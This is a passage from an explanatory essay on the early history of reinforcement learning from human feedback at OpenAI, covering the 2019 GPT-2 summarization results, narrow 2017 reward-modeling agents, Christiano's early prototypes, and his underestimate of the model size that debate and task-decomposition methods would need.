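OpenAI had reasons in 2019 to doubt that imitation would be enough. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on written summaries of Reddit posts (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), only 8 of 30 summaries were accurate. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on human choices to the SFT model's 97 percent of the time. But they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the SFT model's summary just as often, so the margin mostly reflected their liking for copied text. A second version, trained with SFT and then on the same number of human choices, copied far less, but only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate. Adding a learned reward to SFT thus did little for accuracy in a model the size of GPT-2.

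My best guess from this evidence is that an SFT-only chatbot would have been good enough to attract users in 2022, but noticeably worse than the one OpenAI released. Matching OpenAI's would have taken more and better examples, and somebody would have had to judge which were better.

### If reward modeling did it, why were its first skills so narrow?

Each 2017 agent learned a single task. The network that learned backflips could not play Pong, and each Atari game needed its own training run. This was partly by design, since each reward network learned from comparisons about one goal. But InstructGPT's rankings covered many kinds of request, and training on them improved its answers across the whole range. That was possible because GPT-3 could attempt most of those requests before anyone had ranked an answer.

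Christiano recalls an early attempt at RLHF for language with much weaker pretraining. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the GPT models, helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of network than the transformers behind GPT. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first project in 2019, using GPT-2. He gives no measurements, and the prototype may have failed for other reasons, but the 2019 project used the same basic idea with a much better language model.

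A programmer outside OpenAI had a similar experience with the 2019 method. They applied it to tunes written in a text notation, but the reward model never learned the subtler qualities they were listening for. They had labeled the results themselves, so careless labeling by others couldn't have been the cause. They later attributed the failure to the model's small size, since larger models learn more from each example. The code OpenAI released worked only with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

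OpenAI's 2020 team thought its improvement over 2019 came more from better labels than from a larger model. It had changed the labeling process and the model size together, so both may have contributed.

The methods Christiano hoped to build on top of RLHF took even longer. He expected that techniques in which AI systems debate each other, or break a hard question into easier ones for a person to check, would start to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He later concluded he had underestimated the model size they needed by about two orders of magnitude.
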